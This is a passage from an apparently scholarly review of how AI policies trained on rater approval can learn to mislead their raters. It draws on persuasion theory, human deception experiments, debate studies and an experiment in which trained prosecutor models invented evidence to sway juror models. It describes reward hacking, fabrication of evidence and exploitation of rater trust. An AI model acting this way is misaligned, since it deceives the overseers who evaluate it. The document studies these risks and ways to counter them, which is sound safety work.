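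All these results also assume that the sender knows everyone's payoffs. A sender that has to discover its best fixed strategy by experiment may find it more easily against a no-swap-regret learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which this can be done efficiently against such a learner but takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based one.

### Why these raters allow more than a public record does

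Best and Quigley's raters limit a patient sender to 1/3 when they have a full and accurate record. Lin and Chen's raters can have equally good information, but the sender still gets 2/3. The results are compatible because the two kinds of rater use the record differently.

A rater might count supported minus unsupported answers among the favourable displays and approve unless the count is negative. A patient sender can then mislead her about an unsupported answer whenever the count is at least 1, and admit the truth when it is 0. The count never becomes negative, so she approves every favourable display. In the long run, the count is 0 half of the time, when she approves a third of answers, and positive the other half, when she approves all of them, so on average she approves 2/3 of answers.

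One of Best and Quigley's raters would see the same count and work out what the sender is about to do. She would approve a favourable display when the count is 0, knowing that it is honest, and reject one at any positive count, knowing that every answer then gets a favourable display, supported or not. The sender could never use the credit it had built up, so it would have no reason to build any.

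The trial-and-error rater could try to catch up by learning separately for each value of the count. She would then find that favourable displays are reliable when the count is 0 and unreliable when it is higher. But the sender could switch to misleading at random on slightly less than half of unsupported answers, whatever the count. However she grouped her past answers, more than half of the favourably displayed ones in any large group would be supported, so approving them would be right. Best and Quigley's raters would still refuse to trust this sender, because one more misleading display would reduce future trust in it too little to deter it.

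A trial-and-error rater doesn't consider the sender's incentives. She responds to averages, and one more misleading display hardly changes an average over thousands of answers. A lasting rise in the misleading rate does change it, and the sender eventually loses her approval. The sender therefore has to choose among long-run schemes and live with the consequences, as a committed sender does, so her slow learning gives it the commitment it lacked. Lin and Chen point out that Bayesian persuasion and cheap talk are the same game when the receiver learns.

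Best and Quigley's review aggregator has a similar effect because it hides the details of the record from raters. The trial-and-error rater can see all of these details but does not use them to predict the sender's next move.

Learning from averages also removes the problem that mistaken reviews cause under a full record. Lin and Chen's rater needs only an unbiased estimate of how a verdict turned out. If she knows how often reviews are wrong, she can correct for it, and the errors average out over many answers. So the sender can still get close to 2/3 without periods of disbelief, though the rater is right only about 2/3 of the time.

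### Sorting audits by evidence and by verdict

A company could approximate no-swap-regret learning by auditing its raters. It would draw a random sample of past answers, find out which were supported, and group them by the kind of evidence shown and the rater's verdict. If a different verdict would have been better for any group, the company would change its guidelines.

Two kinds of display and two verdicts make four groups of answers, so checking 100 answers from each would take 400 checks. Ten kinds of evidence and a five-point scale make fifty groups, which would take 5,000 checks. The sample has to include rejected answers as well as approved ones.

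Sorting by evidence alone takes less work but can miss a serious problem. In the two-phase example, a final audit of all answers with display 1 would show equal numbers of sound and faulty answers and no reason to prefer rejecting to passing. An audit of only the display 1 answers that raters passed would show that all of them were faulty, and twenty checks would be plenty to reveal this. If the company ran this second audit after the first 50 passes and told raters to reject such answers, the sender would earn 100 from the reversal instead of 1,800.

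Sorting by verdict adds less when raters can only approve or reject, because a rater who learns separately about each kind of evidence and has little regret on each already has little swap regret. The extra sorting is worthwhile when there is a middle verdict, such as "tie", "unsure" or three out of five, which a rater may settle on after her old habit has failed but before she has learned a better one.

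An occasional audit is still not enough for the theoretical guarantee, which requires raters to adjust continually and unpredictably. If a company changes its guidelines all at once on a known date, a sender can exploit the old rule until that date and then adapt. The company could instead introduce each change to a randomly chosen and gradually growing share of its raters, so that a small change in the evidence leads to a small change in the overall approval rate. A no-swap-regret learner gives extra protection but learns more slowly. With five verdicts, ten kinds of evidence and a million answers, the worst-case bounds are about 0.7% of a point per answer for ordinary regret and 1.6% of a point for swap regret, ignoring constants.

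## What people do when they get feedback round after round

The models so far are built on an assumed way of learning. Laboratory experiments can show how people actually learn when someone with different interests repeatedly sends them messages and they later find out the truth. People do learn from being deceived, but what they learn is often narrow, and those who escape deception may become more trusting.

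### What people make of silence

A policy that leaves out an unfavourable test result tells the rater nothing false, so she can protect herself only by asking why the result is missing. Suppose answers have test scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and the policy can show the true score or leave it out. A rater who assumes that a missing score is average will guess 3. The policy then gets the highest ratings by hiding every 1 and 2, and she overrates those answers by 1.5 points on average. If she later learns the hidden scores and lowers her guess to 1.5, the policy gets higher ratings by showing the 2s. Only the 1s stay hidden, and she soon assumes that any missing score is a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

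In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) examined this reasoning in a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information, which Jin and colleagues link to the lack of repeated feedback.

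Feedback can correct this error fairly easily in the example, because the hidden scores are much lower than the rater's guess. But she has to learn the scores of answers that came without a score, and she has to know that a score existed. If nobody had tested half of the answers, the answers without scores would include the untested ones as well as the hidden 1s and 2s, and their average would be about 2.6, so assuming the worst would also be a mistake. A rater looking at two favourable studies has this problem, since she doesn't know whether the policy omitted five others or no others existed.

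### Four true messages and a lie

Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, studied senders who can build trust before an occasion that matters more than the rest. They ran 23 sessions with 417 participants, mostly undergraduates in Paris. In the standard version, each pair of players interacts for twenty periods, and the fifth counts five times as much as any other. In each period, the sender sees the truth, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and sends a message that may be false. The receiver then picks a number between 0 and 1, and earns more the closer it is to the truth. Picking 0.8 after a message of 1 means treating the message as 80% likely to be true. The receiver learns the truth before the next period.

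One sender in five is a computer that always tells the truth. The rest are students who earn more when the receiver is further from the truth. Receivers know the proportion of computers and know that human senders lie half the time on average. In the standard version, receivers don't know what human senders are trying to achieve.

Human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period in about 28% of games. The game's equilibrium, in which receivers anticipate this tactic, predicts 14%. The tactic also earned senders more points than it should have in equilibrium. Those who used it averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier.

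The sender's strategy worked because most receivers kept trusting a sender who had told the truth so far. Of those who had seen four true messages, 57% followed the sender at least as closely in each successive period, including the fifth. Only 24% grew more trusting up to the fourth period and then became cautious in the fifth. These cautious receivers earned about 80 points more over the first five periods.

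An accurate statistic, the average lying rate of one half, may have contributed to the mistake. A receiver who assumes that this rate applies in every period will give a human sender only a 1/16 chance of telling the truth four times in a row. After four true messages, that receiver will think there is an 80% chance that the sender is a computer and a 10% chance that the next message is false. In fact, the fifth message was false about half of the time, and the sender was slightly more likely to be a human about to lie than a computer. On average, receivers acted as though the chance of a false message was a little under 30%.

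A company could cause the same error by telling its raters how often a policy misleads them overall. If the policy is reliable on routine questions and misleads mostly on important ones, the overall rate will be too high for the routine questions and too low for the important ones.

Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results by supposing that about a quarter of players reason strategically and the rest assume their opponents behave the same way in every period. This explanation also fits several variants. When only one sender in ten was a computer, human senders still used the tactic about 25% of the time, although the equilibrium rate falls to 7.5%. When the fifth period counted ten times as much as the others, use of the tactic fell to 19%, although the equilibrium rate rises.

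When the game ended after the fifth period, senders used the tactic only 5% of the time, which neither the equilibrium nor the mixture of reasoning types explains. One possible reason for the difference is that senders in the twenty-period game were allotted nine to eleven lies and had to tell the truth in the other periods, so they lost little by sending some of the required true messages early. Ettinger and Jehiel set no such quota in the short version. A policy that earns approval by misleading on each answer does not have to tell the truth a set number of times, so the 28% figure may overstate how readily it would wait before misleading.

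### What one deception teaches

Each participant played the standard game five times with newly matched partners. The share of receivers who kept trusting through the important period was 56% in the first two games and 56% in the last. This unchanged average doesn't rule out learning, because it combines receivers with very different experiences.

The table covers receivers in their fourth and fifth games who had seen four true messages. "Deceived before" means that in an earlier game the receiver had met a sender who told the truth four times and then lied. In the version with known aims, everybody knew how human senders earned points.

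| Receiver's situation | Trust never fell | Cautious only in the important period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard game, never deceived | 74% | 3% |
| Standard game, deceived before | 48% | 30% |
| Known aims, never deceived | 42% | 17% |
| Known aims, deceived before | 13% | 60% |

The difference between the groups is probably mostly an effect of the deception, because the computer matched players at random, although the groups are small. In the standard game, the receivers who hadn't encountered the tactic ended up more trusting than receivers had been at the start. Their feedback was accurate, but it came from senders who hadn't tried this deception on them.

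A receiver had about a 22% chance of encountering the tactic in any one game, so more than a third would not have encountered it after four games. Raters who work alone would be in a similar position unless the company shared each rater's experiences with the others.

People learned much more from experience in the version where they knew the senders' aims. In that version, building trust and then exploiting it earned senders 375 points in the first game and 386 in the second, compared with 298 and 257 for other tactics. From the third game on, the difference was no longer statistically significant, because learning had removed most or all of the tactic's advantage. Companies could give raters the equivalent information with almost no effort, by telling them that training rewards the policy for winning their approval, whether or not its answer is supported.

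### When admitting the truth earns nothing

Receivers can learn to distrust a sender without giving it a reason to be honest. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, found that most pairs ended up close to babbling even in relationships where honesty can be an equilibrium.

In their game, an investment is good or bad with equal probability. The sender knows which, and recommends investing or not. The receiver then invests fully, partially or not at all, which gives the sender a payoff of 1, 1/3 or 0. The sender therefore wants full investment whether the investment is good or bad, just as a policy is rewarded for approval whether or not its answer is right. Each round has a 3/4 chance of being followed by another, so after any round players can expect three more on average. Participants played fifteen of these repeated games.

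The *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2019) reports results for the last eight relationships. Senders with a fixed partner admitted that a bad investment was bad only 26% of the time, compared with 40% in the first round of a relationship, so honesty declined as the relationship went on. When senders recommended investing, receivers invested fully only 25% of the time.

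Better feedback raised admissions only to 32%. With ordinary feedback, a receiver who has made a good investment can't tell an honest sender from one that always recommends investing. Wilson and Vespa therefore ran a version in which senders chose their messages for both cases in advance, and receivers saw both choices after each round. Receivers then knew the sender's full scheme for that round, which is more than most raters will ever learn about a policy.

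Letting the players chat beforehand had a much larger effect. Senders then admitted bad investments 80% of the time, and receivers invested fully after 83% of favourable recommendations. In about three quarters of the chats, players mentioned an arrangement in which the sender tells the truth and the receiver still invests partially after an admission. Wilson and Vespa call the extra payment the sender gets from this partial investment an information rent.

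Whether the sender does better by lying depends on how the receiver responds to an admission. If the receiver invests nothing after an admission, an honest sender averages 1/2 per round, so admitting a bad investment gives it 0 now and about 1.5 over the following rounds. Lying is better, because it gives the sender 1 now and another 1 later, even if the receiver ignores the sender from then on and always invests partially. If the receiver instead invests partially after an admission, honesty gives the sender 1/3 now and 2/3 in each later round. That totals about 2.33, more than the 2 it can get by lying.

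In the running example, the equivalent would be to give the policy partial credit for admitting that an answer is unsupported. If reviews are accurate and each admission earns a third of an approval, the patience δ needed for the threat of permanent disbelief to keep a sender honest falls from 3/4 to about 0.55. The credit also weakens the policy's incentive to produce supported answers. It isn't enough to keep a policy honest if it has no stake in later episodes, because misleading still gains it two thirds of an approval.

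### Outcomes that look like honesty

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate feedback about outcomes. Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, studied reporters who want evaluators to think they are well informed. The evaluators struggled to learn the reporters' strategies. They also reacted more strongly to whether a report proved accurate when reporters were more likely to misreport, the opposite of what theory predicts. In the working-paper version, a model in which evaluators mistake accuracy for truthfulness fits their behaviour well.

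A weather forecaster in a place where nine days in ten are dry can ignore all the evidence, forecast dry weather every day and still be right 90% of the time. Similarly, a policy that presents every answer favourably will have a very good record in an easy subject where 90% of the answers are supported. Its misleading rate is still 1, because it presents every unsupported answer favourably too. If raters take that record as evidence of honesty and trust the policy as much in a subject where only a third of its answers are supported, they will be wrong about two thirds of them.

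In the experiment, evaluators overreacted to reporters' accuracy, which reduced the reporters' incentive to misreport, so more information reached the evaluators. This effect depends on reporters being able to improve their accuracy by reporting what they know. A policy that gains approval regardless of the truth has no such incentive to report accurately unless the later outcome affects its reward.

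### Judges and skilled advocates

The messages in these games are single words or numbers, while an AI system can argue, choose quotations and respond to questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested people who judged such arguments and learned the right answer after every session. The 19 participants worked at New York University, and 12 were undergraduates on its debate team.

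The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that she couldn't read. In the version closest to ordinary rating, which Michael and colleagues call consultancy, one adviser who had read the story argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half of the time. The adviser could quote short passages, and the judge could ask questions for as long as she liked, but each extra round slightly lowered her score.

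In 96 sessions with human advisers, judges reached the right answer 74% of the time. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. In 76 sessions with GPT-4 as the adviser, judges accepted the wrong answer only 13% of the time, but they were also less willing to believe GPT-4 when it was right.

These figures give an approximate approval rate if we count accepting the adviser's answer as approval and assume that half the assignments are right and half are wrong. The honest value is then 1/2.

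| Adviser | Approval when right | Approval when wrong | Overall approval | Adviser's advantage | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 0.44 | −0.06 | 80% |
| Skilled humans | about 88% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.14 | 74% |

The better advocates had an advantage even against judges who got immediate feedback and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. GPT-4 was poor at arguing for wrong answers in 2023, and nobody had trained it to persuade these judges, so its row reflects a weak advocate, not today's systems.

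Judges in consultancies made about 25 mistakes, and in 52% of them the judge failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Judges who discussed their mistakes concluded that they should press for more evidence, ask the adviser to extend specific quotations, and request passages from parts of the story that the adviser hadn't covered. They also advised one another not to trust an adviser just because the adviser was responsive.

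The same people took turns as advisers, and they learned from the discussions too. Dishonest advisers found that they could say the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or seem cooperative when the judge grew suspicious. Michael and colleagues gave every judge feedback because they wanted judges to be as effective as possible, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback improved accuracy or whether judges learned faster than advisers.

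Missing evidence was less of a problem when a second adviser argued for a different answer, and accuracy was 84%. But in 38% of the mistakes in these debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19, with 448 sessions involving a single AI adviser and 448 involving two opposing ones. Judges were more accurate after debate. Among judges who started with mainstream views and stayed wrong about a claim, confidence rose by 20.0% after a single adviser and by 9.9% after a debate. A rater who deals with one persuasive source many times may therefore grow more confident in her mistakes unless she learns from outcomes that she was wrong.

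### Suspicion, tricks and omissions

When a rater becomes harder to persuade, she may have become more suspicious of everything, learned to recognize a particular trick, or started to look for what is missing. These changes affect accuracy very differently. The table applies a simple version of each to the committed sender in the running example, which misleads on half of the unsupported answers.

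| What the rater does after learning | Approval rate | Rater accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still approves every favourable display | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Rejects a random half of favourable displays | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Recognizes a trick used in half of the misleading displays | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Demands evidence that only supported answers have | 0.33 | 1 |

General suspicion removes the sender's whole advantage but doesn't make the rater more accurate. Against an honest sender, it would lower her accuracy from 1 to 5/6. Recognizing a trick helps only while the policy keeps using it. If training moves the policy to tricks she doesn't know, her approval rate and accuracy both return to 0.67. Demanding the missing evidence protects her against a wider range of tricks, but only if she knows what to ask for and the policy can't fake it.

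Receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment seem mostly to have learned to recognize a trick. The deceived receivers who became cautious in the important period had still grown more trusting before it. They had learned when to expect a lie, which would have helped them less if the sender had lied at a different time or nobody had marked the important period in advance. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study did learn to ask about omissions, after discussing cases with people who had read the whole story. Being told only whether they were right or wrong would have taught them less, because it wouldn't have shown them which passage to ask for.

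Advance instruction seems to produce a mixture of these effects. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training, with examples of bias and manipulation. The control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then interacted with an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without any good cause, or recommended hotels while featuring certain ones.

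The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing without the tutorial would have about a 37% chance after it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds.

Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which suggests some general suspicion. But among the people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did (an average of $71.81 versus $62.54) and less to the agent with no good cause ($43.18 versus $60.82). They also spent longer with the hotel agent and rated it as more ethical. These differences hint that they were better at telling the appeals apart, although the payment comparison covers only people the agent had already persuaded.

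The tutorial didn't reduce stated trust in AI significantly more than the video did, so a survey of raters' trust could miss a change in how easily a policy persuades them. Fan and colleagues gave the instruction once, before a single encounter. Their results don't show whether its effect would last over many rounds or hold up against a policy that adapts to it.

### From students to paid raters

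Paid raters have much more practice than any of these participants. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers played five games in under two hours, while a rater may judge thousands of answers. The deceived receivers' behaviour suggests that practice would help, and Ettinger and Jehiel expect the kind of error they found to become less common with experience. They also point out that newcomers keep replacing experienced people. In a rating programme with high turnover, many raters could always be as inexperienced as the students were.

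Because of other differences, the experiments overstate how well raters would do. The students learned the truth after every period, at no cost and without error, while raters often wait weeks for an outcome or hear only about answers they approved. The students also knew which period was important, and nearly everything they earned depended on their decisions. Raters who are paid by the number of answers have a reason to hurry. Even Michael and colleagues' judges, whose hourly pay didn't depend on speed, sometimes stopped too early. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after a single round.

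The senders also differ, since most students in Ettinger and Jehiel's game didn't use the tactic that earned the most, while a training algorithm can try many more variations and reinforce whatever wins approval. But because training often rewards answers one at a time, the experiments on selective evidence and skilled argument are probably closer to ordinary AI training than the experiment on building trust. The percentages from any of these experiments are unlikely to carry over to AI training.

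A company could measure the effect on its own raters by giving outcome feedback to a randomly chosen half of them. It would need to test both groups on new answers whose correctness it already knows, and to count mistaken approvals separately from mistaken rejections. If raters without feedback catch 60% of misleading answers, detecting a rise to 70% would take about 350 misleading answers in each group, and more if verdicts from the same rater tend to be alike. Including some tricks that neither group had seen before would show whether the feedback also helped raters catch tricks it hadn't covered.

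## A policy that learns what its raters accept

The students who played senders in those experiments had read the rules of the game, but a policy starts training with much less information. It isn't given the level of confidence raters want before they approve an answer, and it may have no estimate of how many of its own answers are supported. It learns what raters accept by presenting evidence to them and receiving their approval or rejection.

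Researchers call this problem online Bayesian persuasion. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, study a sender that starts out knowing neither the base rate nor what the rater wants. Each round has four steps:

1. The sender commits to a scheme, and the rater learns what it is.
2. The sender sees whether the answer is supported and picks a display according to the scheme.
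3. The rater, who knows the base rate, applies Bayes's rule and gives the verdict that is best for her.
4. The sender sees her verdict.

The sender's regret is what it loses by having to learn. Over T answers,

R(T) = T × commitment value − expected total approvals.

In the running example, the first term is 2T/3.

In Bacchiocchi and colleagues' algorithm, the sender first estimates the base rate by counting how many answers are supported. It then tests schemes to learn which displays lead to which verdicts, and uses a nearly optimal scheme for the remaining rounds. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 approvals lost over a million answers. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, because two base rates can be so close that telling them apart requires counting many answers.

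The constants can be large. One is the number of ways to choose d items from d + n, where d is the number of kinds of answer and n is the number of possible verdicts. It grows from 6 with two kinds of answer and two verdicts to 3,003 with ten kinds and five verdicts. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that some exponential growth of this sort is unavoidable.

### Finding the limit from below

A sender that only wants approval from a yes-or-no rater has a much easier problem. If the rater requires a chance of support of at least q, she approves favourable displays as long as the misleading rate is no higher than

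u* = μ0(1 − q) ÷ (q(1 − μ0)).

With a base rate of 1/3, this limit is 1/2 when q = 1/2 and 1/8 when q = 4/5. The sender needs to know only u*, not the base rate or q.

The limit also depends on any bias in how the rater reads evidence. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study receivers who move only part of the way from the base rate to the belief that Bayes's rule implies. In the running example, a rater who moves 80% of the way approves only if the true chance of support is at least 0.54, so u* falls from 0.50 to 0.42. A rater who moves less than 25% of the way never approves anything. Pan and colleagues show that the yes-or-no problem still reduces to a single unknown threshold if the sender doesn't know the base rate either.

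The sender loses far more approval by going over the limit than by staying under it. At u = 0.45, the approval rate is 0.63 instead of 0.67. At u = 0.51, raters who know the scheme reject every favourable display, including those on supported answers, so the approval rate is 0 and the loss per answer is twenty times as large as at 0.45.

Pan and colleagues' sender raises its rate toward u* from below. After each overshoot, it returns to the last rate that worked and continues with the square of its previous step size, so the steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Six step sizes are enough to reach a precision of one in a million, with at most six overshoots, and the many small steps just below u* lose very little. Repeatedly trying the midpoint of the range where u* might lie would take about 20 trials to reach the same precision, and any of them may overshoot. The sender's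 regret grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of T, which is the slowest growth possible. Feng, Tang and Xu (2022), in *No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users*, had achieved the same growth for a video platform that sees only whether users watch or skip what it recommends.

These senders learn quickly because the rater immediately knows each new scheme and reacts to a rise in u from 0.50 to 0.51. Raters who had to detect that rise from outcomes would need to check about 40,000 favourably shown answers. The results are therefore better evidence that a sender's ignorance of the raters' standards doesn't protect the raters than of how fast a real policy would find the limit.

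### Raters who check for themselves or hold out

Raters often know something that the policy didn't show them. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) models a receiver who also consults a source the sender can't see, as a shopper might read an independent review site.

Suppose each rater in the running example runs a quick search that exposes one in five misleading displays and never raises a false alarm. A search that finds nothing wrong slightly reassures her, so the sender can raise u from 0.50 to 0.625. She still approves two thirds of all answers and is right two thirds of the time. Her searches improve her accuracy only if they expose more than half of the misleading displays. If they expose three quarters, the sender misleads on every unsupported answer, its approval rate falls to 1/2, and she is right 5/6 of the time.

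Private information also slows the sender's learning. A single rejection no longer proves that the sender went over the limit, since the rater may have found a problem herself. The sender has to look for sudden jumps in how often she rejects each kind of answer as the evidence gets stronger. Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm has regret that grows roughly with T to the power 3/4. Over a million answers, that is a regret of about 32,000 approvals, again ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for a square-root rate. Their sender already knows the base rate and the rater's preferences, and the result covers only two verdicts and an outside source that never changes.

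Differences among raters are less of an obstacle. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion*, let an adversary choose which type of receiver the sender meets in each round. If the sender knows the possible types, its regret still grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. However, this regret is measured against the best single scheme for the whole sequence, which may do much worse than schemes tailored to each receiver.

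A rater who knows that the sender is learning from her could pretend to be stricter than she is. At u = 1/2 she gains nothing by approving, so she can reject without loss. If she keeps rejecting until u falls to 1/8, she will be right 11/12 of the time instead of 2/3. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, protect the sender from this tactic by making it wait a fixed number of rounds before acting on a verdict. A rater who cares less about distant rounds then has little reason to sacrifice anything now. The sender's regret grows with the square of the logarithm of T, but this result depends on the rater being impatient.

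An individual rater who expects to leave next month is impatient in this sense, but the company that employs her doesn't have to be. It could tell all its raters to insist on a 4/5 chance of support and keep that rule for years. A policy that learned what they accept would then learn to mislead less, as long as the raters could tell whether its evidence met the standard.

### A policy that follows its approvals

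In this invented example of a simpler learner, a policy presents answers in batches. It misleads slightly more in the next batch if raters approve the favourable displays in the current one, and slightly less if they reject them. The raters know the current misleading rate and approve when it is at most 1/2.

The policy starts out honest and raises u in steps of 0.05. At 0.55 the raters reject everything, so it returns to 0.50, regains their approval and raises u to 0.55 again. The table gives long-run averages for this rule and three variations.

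| Change in u after approval | Change in u after rejection | Rate that raters respond to | Range of u | Approval rate | Rater accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | current | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| +0.01 | −0.05 | current | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| +0.05 | −0.01 | current | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 20 batches old | 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

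In the first three rows, the raters' reactions cap the misleading rate near 1/2, but the raters are right only about as often as if they rejected everything. The policy doesn't necessarily benefit either. If it raises its misleading rate quickly and lowers it slowly, it spends most of its time just above the limit and does much worse than an honest sender.

In the last row, raters respond to old information, and the policy swings between complete honesty and complete deception. Raters still approve when it misleads on everything and still reject after it has become honest, so they would do better to reject everything. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) found a similar dependence on speed in a different setting, where people adapt to a decision-maker's predictive model. The side that updates faster effectively becomes the follower,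 responding to what the other side has already chosen. The sender's commitment value rests on the assumption that raters are the followers. A policy that updates faster than the guidelines becomes the follower instead, and can exploit whatever they currently allow.

### The Old Bailey experiment

Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment shows what training can do when the rater doesn't change. They used 1,221 games based on trials at London's Central Criminal Court between 1674 and 1913, with 1,121 for training and 100 for testing. The prosecutors were Qwen3 language models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the rater was a larger Qwen model that played the juror.

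The prosecutor makes three arguments from a list of evidence that the juror can't see. The juror states a probability of conviction after each argument, and the final probability determines the reward. Wei and colleagues trained each prosecutor for 100 steps, against either a neutral juror who started at 50% or a stubborn one who started at 10%. The stubborn juror's instructions were to update reluctantly and to require "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence".

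Training overcame this reluctance. The stubborn juror's probability of guilt now rose by an average of 0.86 for both prosecutors, up from 0.49 for the smaller and 0.37 for the larger. A juror who began 90% sure of innocence therefore ended about 96% sure of guilt.

The rise to more than six fabricated claims per game came in games against this stubborn juror. After training, the smaller prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games against the neutral juror and in nearly all games against the stubborn one. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, it made up a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house, although the trial records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

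One likely reason is that the stubborn juror was hard to convince but did not doubt the evidence. The instructions told both jurors that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was true. Such a juror asks for stronger evidence but cannot check it, so the prosecutor can easily meet the standard by inventing some. In the running example, raising the required chance of support from 1/2 to 4/5 cuts the sender's best misleading rate to 1/8, but only because raters know the scheme. If raters believe whatever evidence they see, the policy may just learn to meet a higher standard by showing more impressive evidence.

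The juror seems to have been capable of detecting the fabrications but lacked the information to do so. When Wei and colleagues gave the same Qwen model the evidence list and had it audit the arguments, it found the fabrications. Human annotators reviewed 30 of these audited games and agreed with 95% of the model's judgments.

Honest arguments could also earn reward. Across 8,800 games, Wei and colleagues compared the juror's final probability with the use of 42 tactics, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Appeals to logic were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction, but so were misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe. These are correlations, but they suggest that training rewarded whatever convinced the juror, honest or not. The habits also spread to selling a house and giving nutrition advice, although neither was part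 of the training, and the larger prosecutor's fabrications more than doubled in both.

This is the closest evidence on how training responds to sceptical raters, but the jurors never learned, because each game started afresh and nobody told them afterwards which exhibits were real. So falling approval couldn't restrain the prosecutor as it restrains the policy in the batch example. A useful follow-up would tell the juror after each batch how many of the cited items were on the list, and see whether fabrication levelled off.

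### Which safeguards helped

Wei and colleagues tried listing permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt, fine-tuning the prosecutor on honest examples before the main training, and subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic it used. The table shows how much the use of misleading and coercive tactics fell against the stubborn juror.

| Safeguard | When measured | Fall in such tactics, 4B model | Fall in such tactics, 8B model |
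| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the prompt | before training on the juror | 6% | 14% |
| Rules and its own honest examples | before training on the juror | 19% | 27% |
| Rules and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | before training on the juror | 45% | 16% |
| Rules and penalty | after 200 steps | 57% | 55% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty | after 200 steps | 72% | 61% |

The effect of rules and examples alone didn't last. Once the juror's belief became the only reward, the models soon went back to forbidden tactics, even when they correctly identified those tactics as forbidden in their written reasoning. Teaching the models to recognize fabrications didn't solve the problem either.

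The penalty worked better because a tactic penalized by 0.3 increases the reward only if it raises the juror's probability by more than 0.3. The prosecutors also improved less at persuasion. Training with rules and a penalty improved the average rise in probability by about 27%, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger when they were trained with the basic prompt and no penalty. Adding the GPT-5.4-mini examples recovered some of the difference, especially for the larger model, whose improvement rose to 49%.

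Penalties reduced coercion more than they reduced distortion of the evidence. They also depended on an auditor that had the complete evidence list for every game, which a company seldom has for real answers. The list of forbidden tactics didn't include leaving out evidence, so a prosecutor that presented only true items and omitted everything in the defendant's favour would have incurred no penalty.

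### Whether a trained policy has a stake in future trust

Reputation restrains a sender only if the sender will give up an approval now to win more later. When raters have a full and accurate record, this requires the sender to value each episode at least 3/4 as much as the one before. Ordinary training on approval sets that fraction to zero. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that developers usually apply the standard algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) as if each response were a separate episode with an immediate reward. The Old Bailey prosecutors got credit for how one argument prepared the juror for the next, but only within the same trial.

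Wei and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the answer is unsupported, and half of the attempts present it favourably while the other half admit the problem. If raters approve 90% of the favourable displays and none of the admissions, the average scores are 0.9 and 0. If trust has collapsed and raters approve only 10% of the favourable displays, the averages are 0.1 and 0. The misleading attempts have the higher average in both cases. The policy can therefore use up its raters' trust without planning to, and the fall in approvals doesn't teach it to stop.

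In the batch example, the policy misleads less when approvals stop. A serious objection is that answer-by-answer training can produce the same behaviour if misleading carries a small penalty. Suppose an automated check subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each misleading display. Misleading then gains 0.9 when raters approve favourable displays and loses 0.1 when they don't.

If u moves in proportion to these amounts, it rises nine times as fast as it falls. It still stays near 1/2, but raters reject everything about 90% of the time, and the approval rate averages about 0.07. An honest policy would get 0.33, and one that stayed just below the limit would get nearly 0.67. Training without credit for future trust can therefore greatly reduce the policy's approval rate, while raters are still right only about two thirds of the time.

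A policy trained this way can still learn to respond to a rater's existing trust. If the prompt shows which guidelines a rater follows, or a conversation reveals that she is suspicious, the policy may learn to mislead trusting raters and be honest with wary ones. Its record could then look like a deliberate cycle of building trust and then exploiting it, although training never rewarded it for building trust.

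### When a longer horizon would change this

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish incentives that exist from incentives a learner can discover. A system that predicts which articles people will click can improve its score by predicting better or by making people more predictable. The incentive to make people more predictable stays hidden if training never connects current choices to later scores, but a change in the training method can reveal it.

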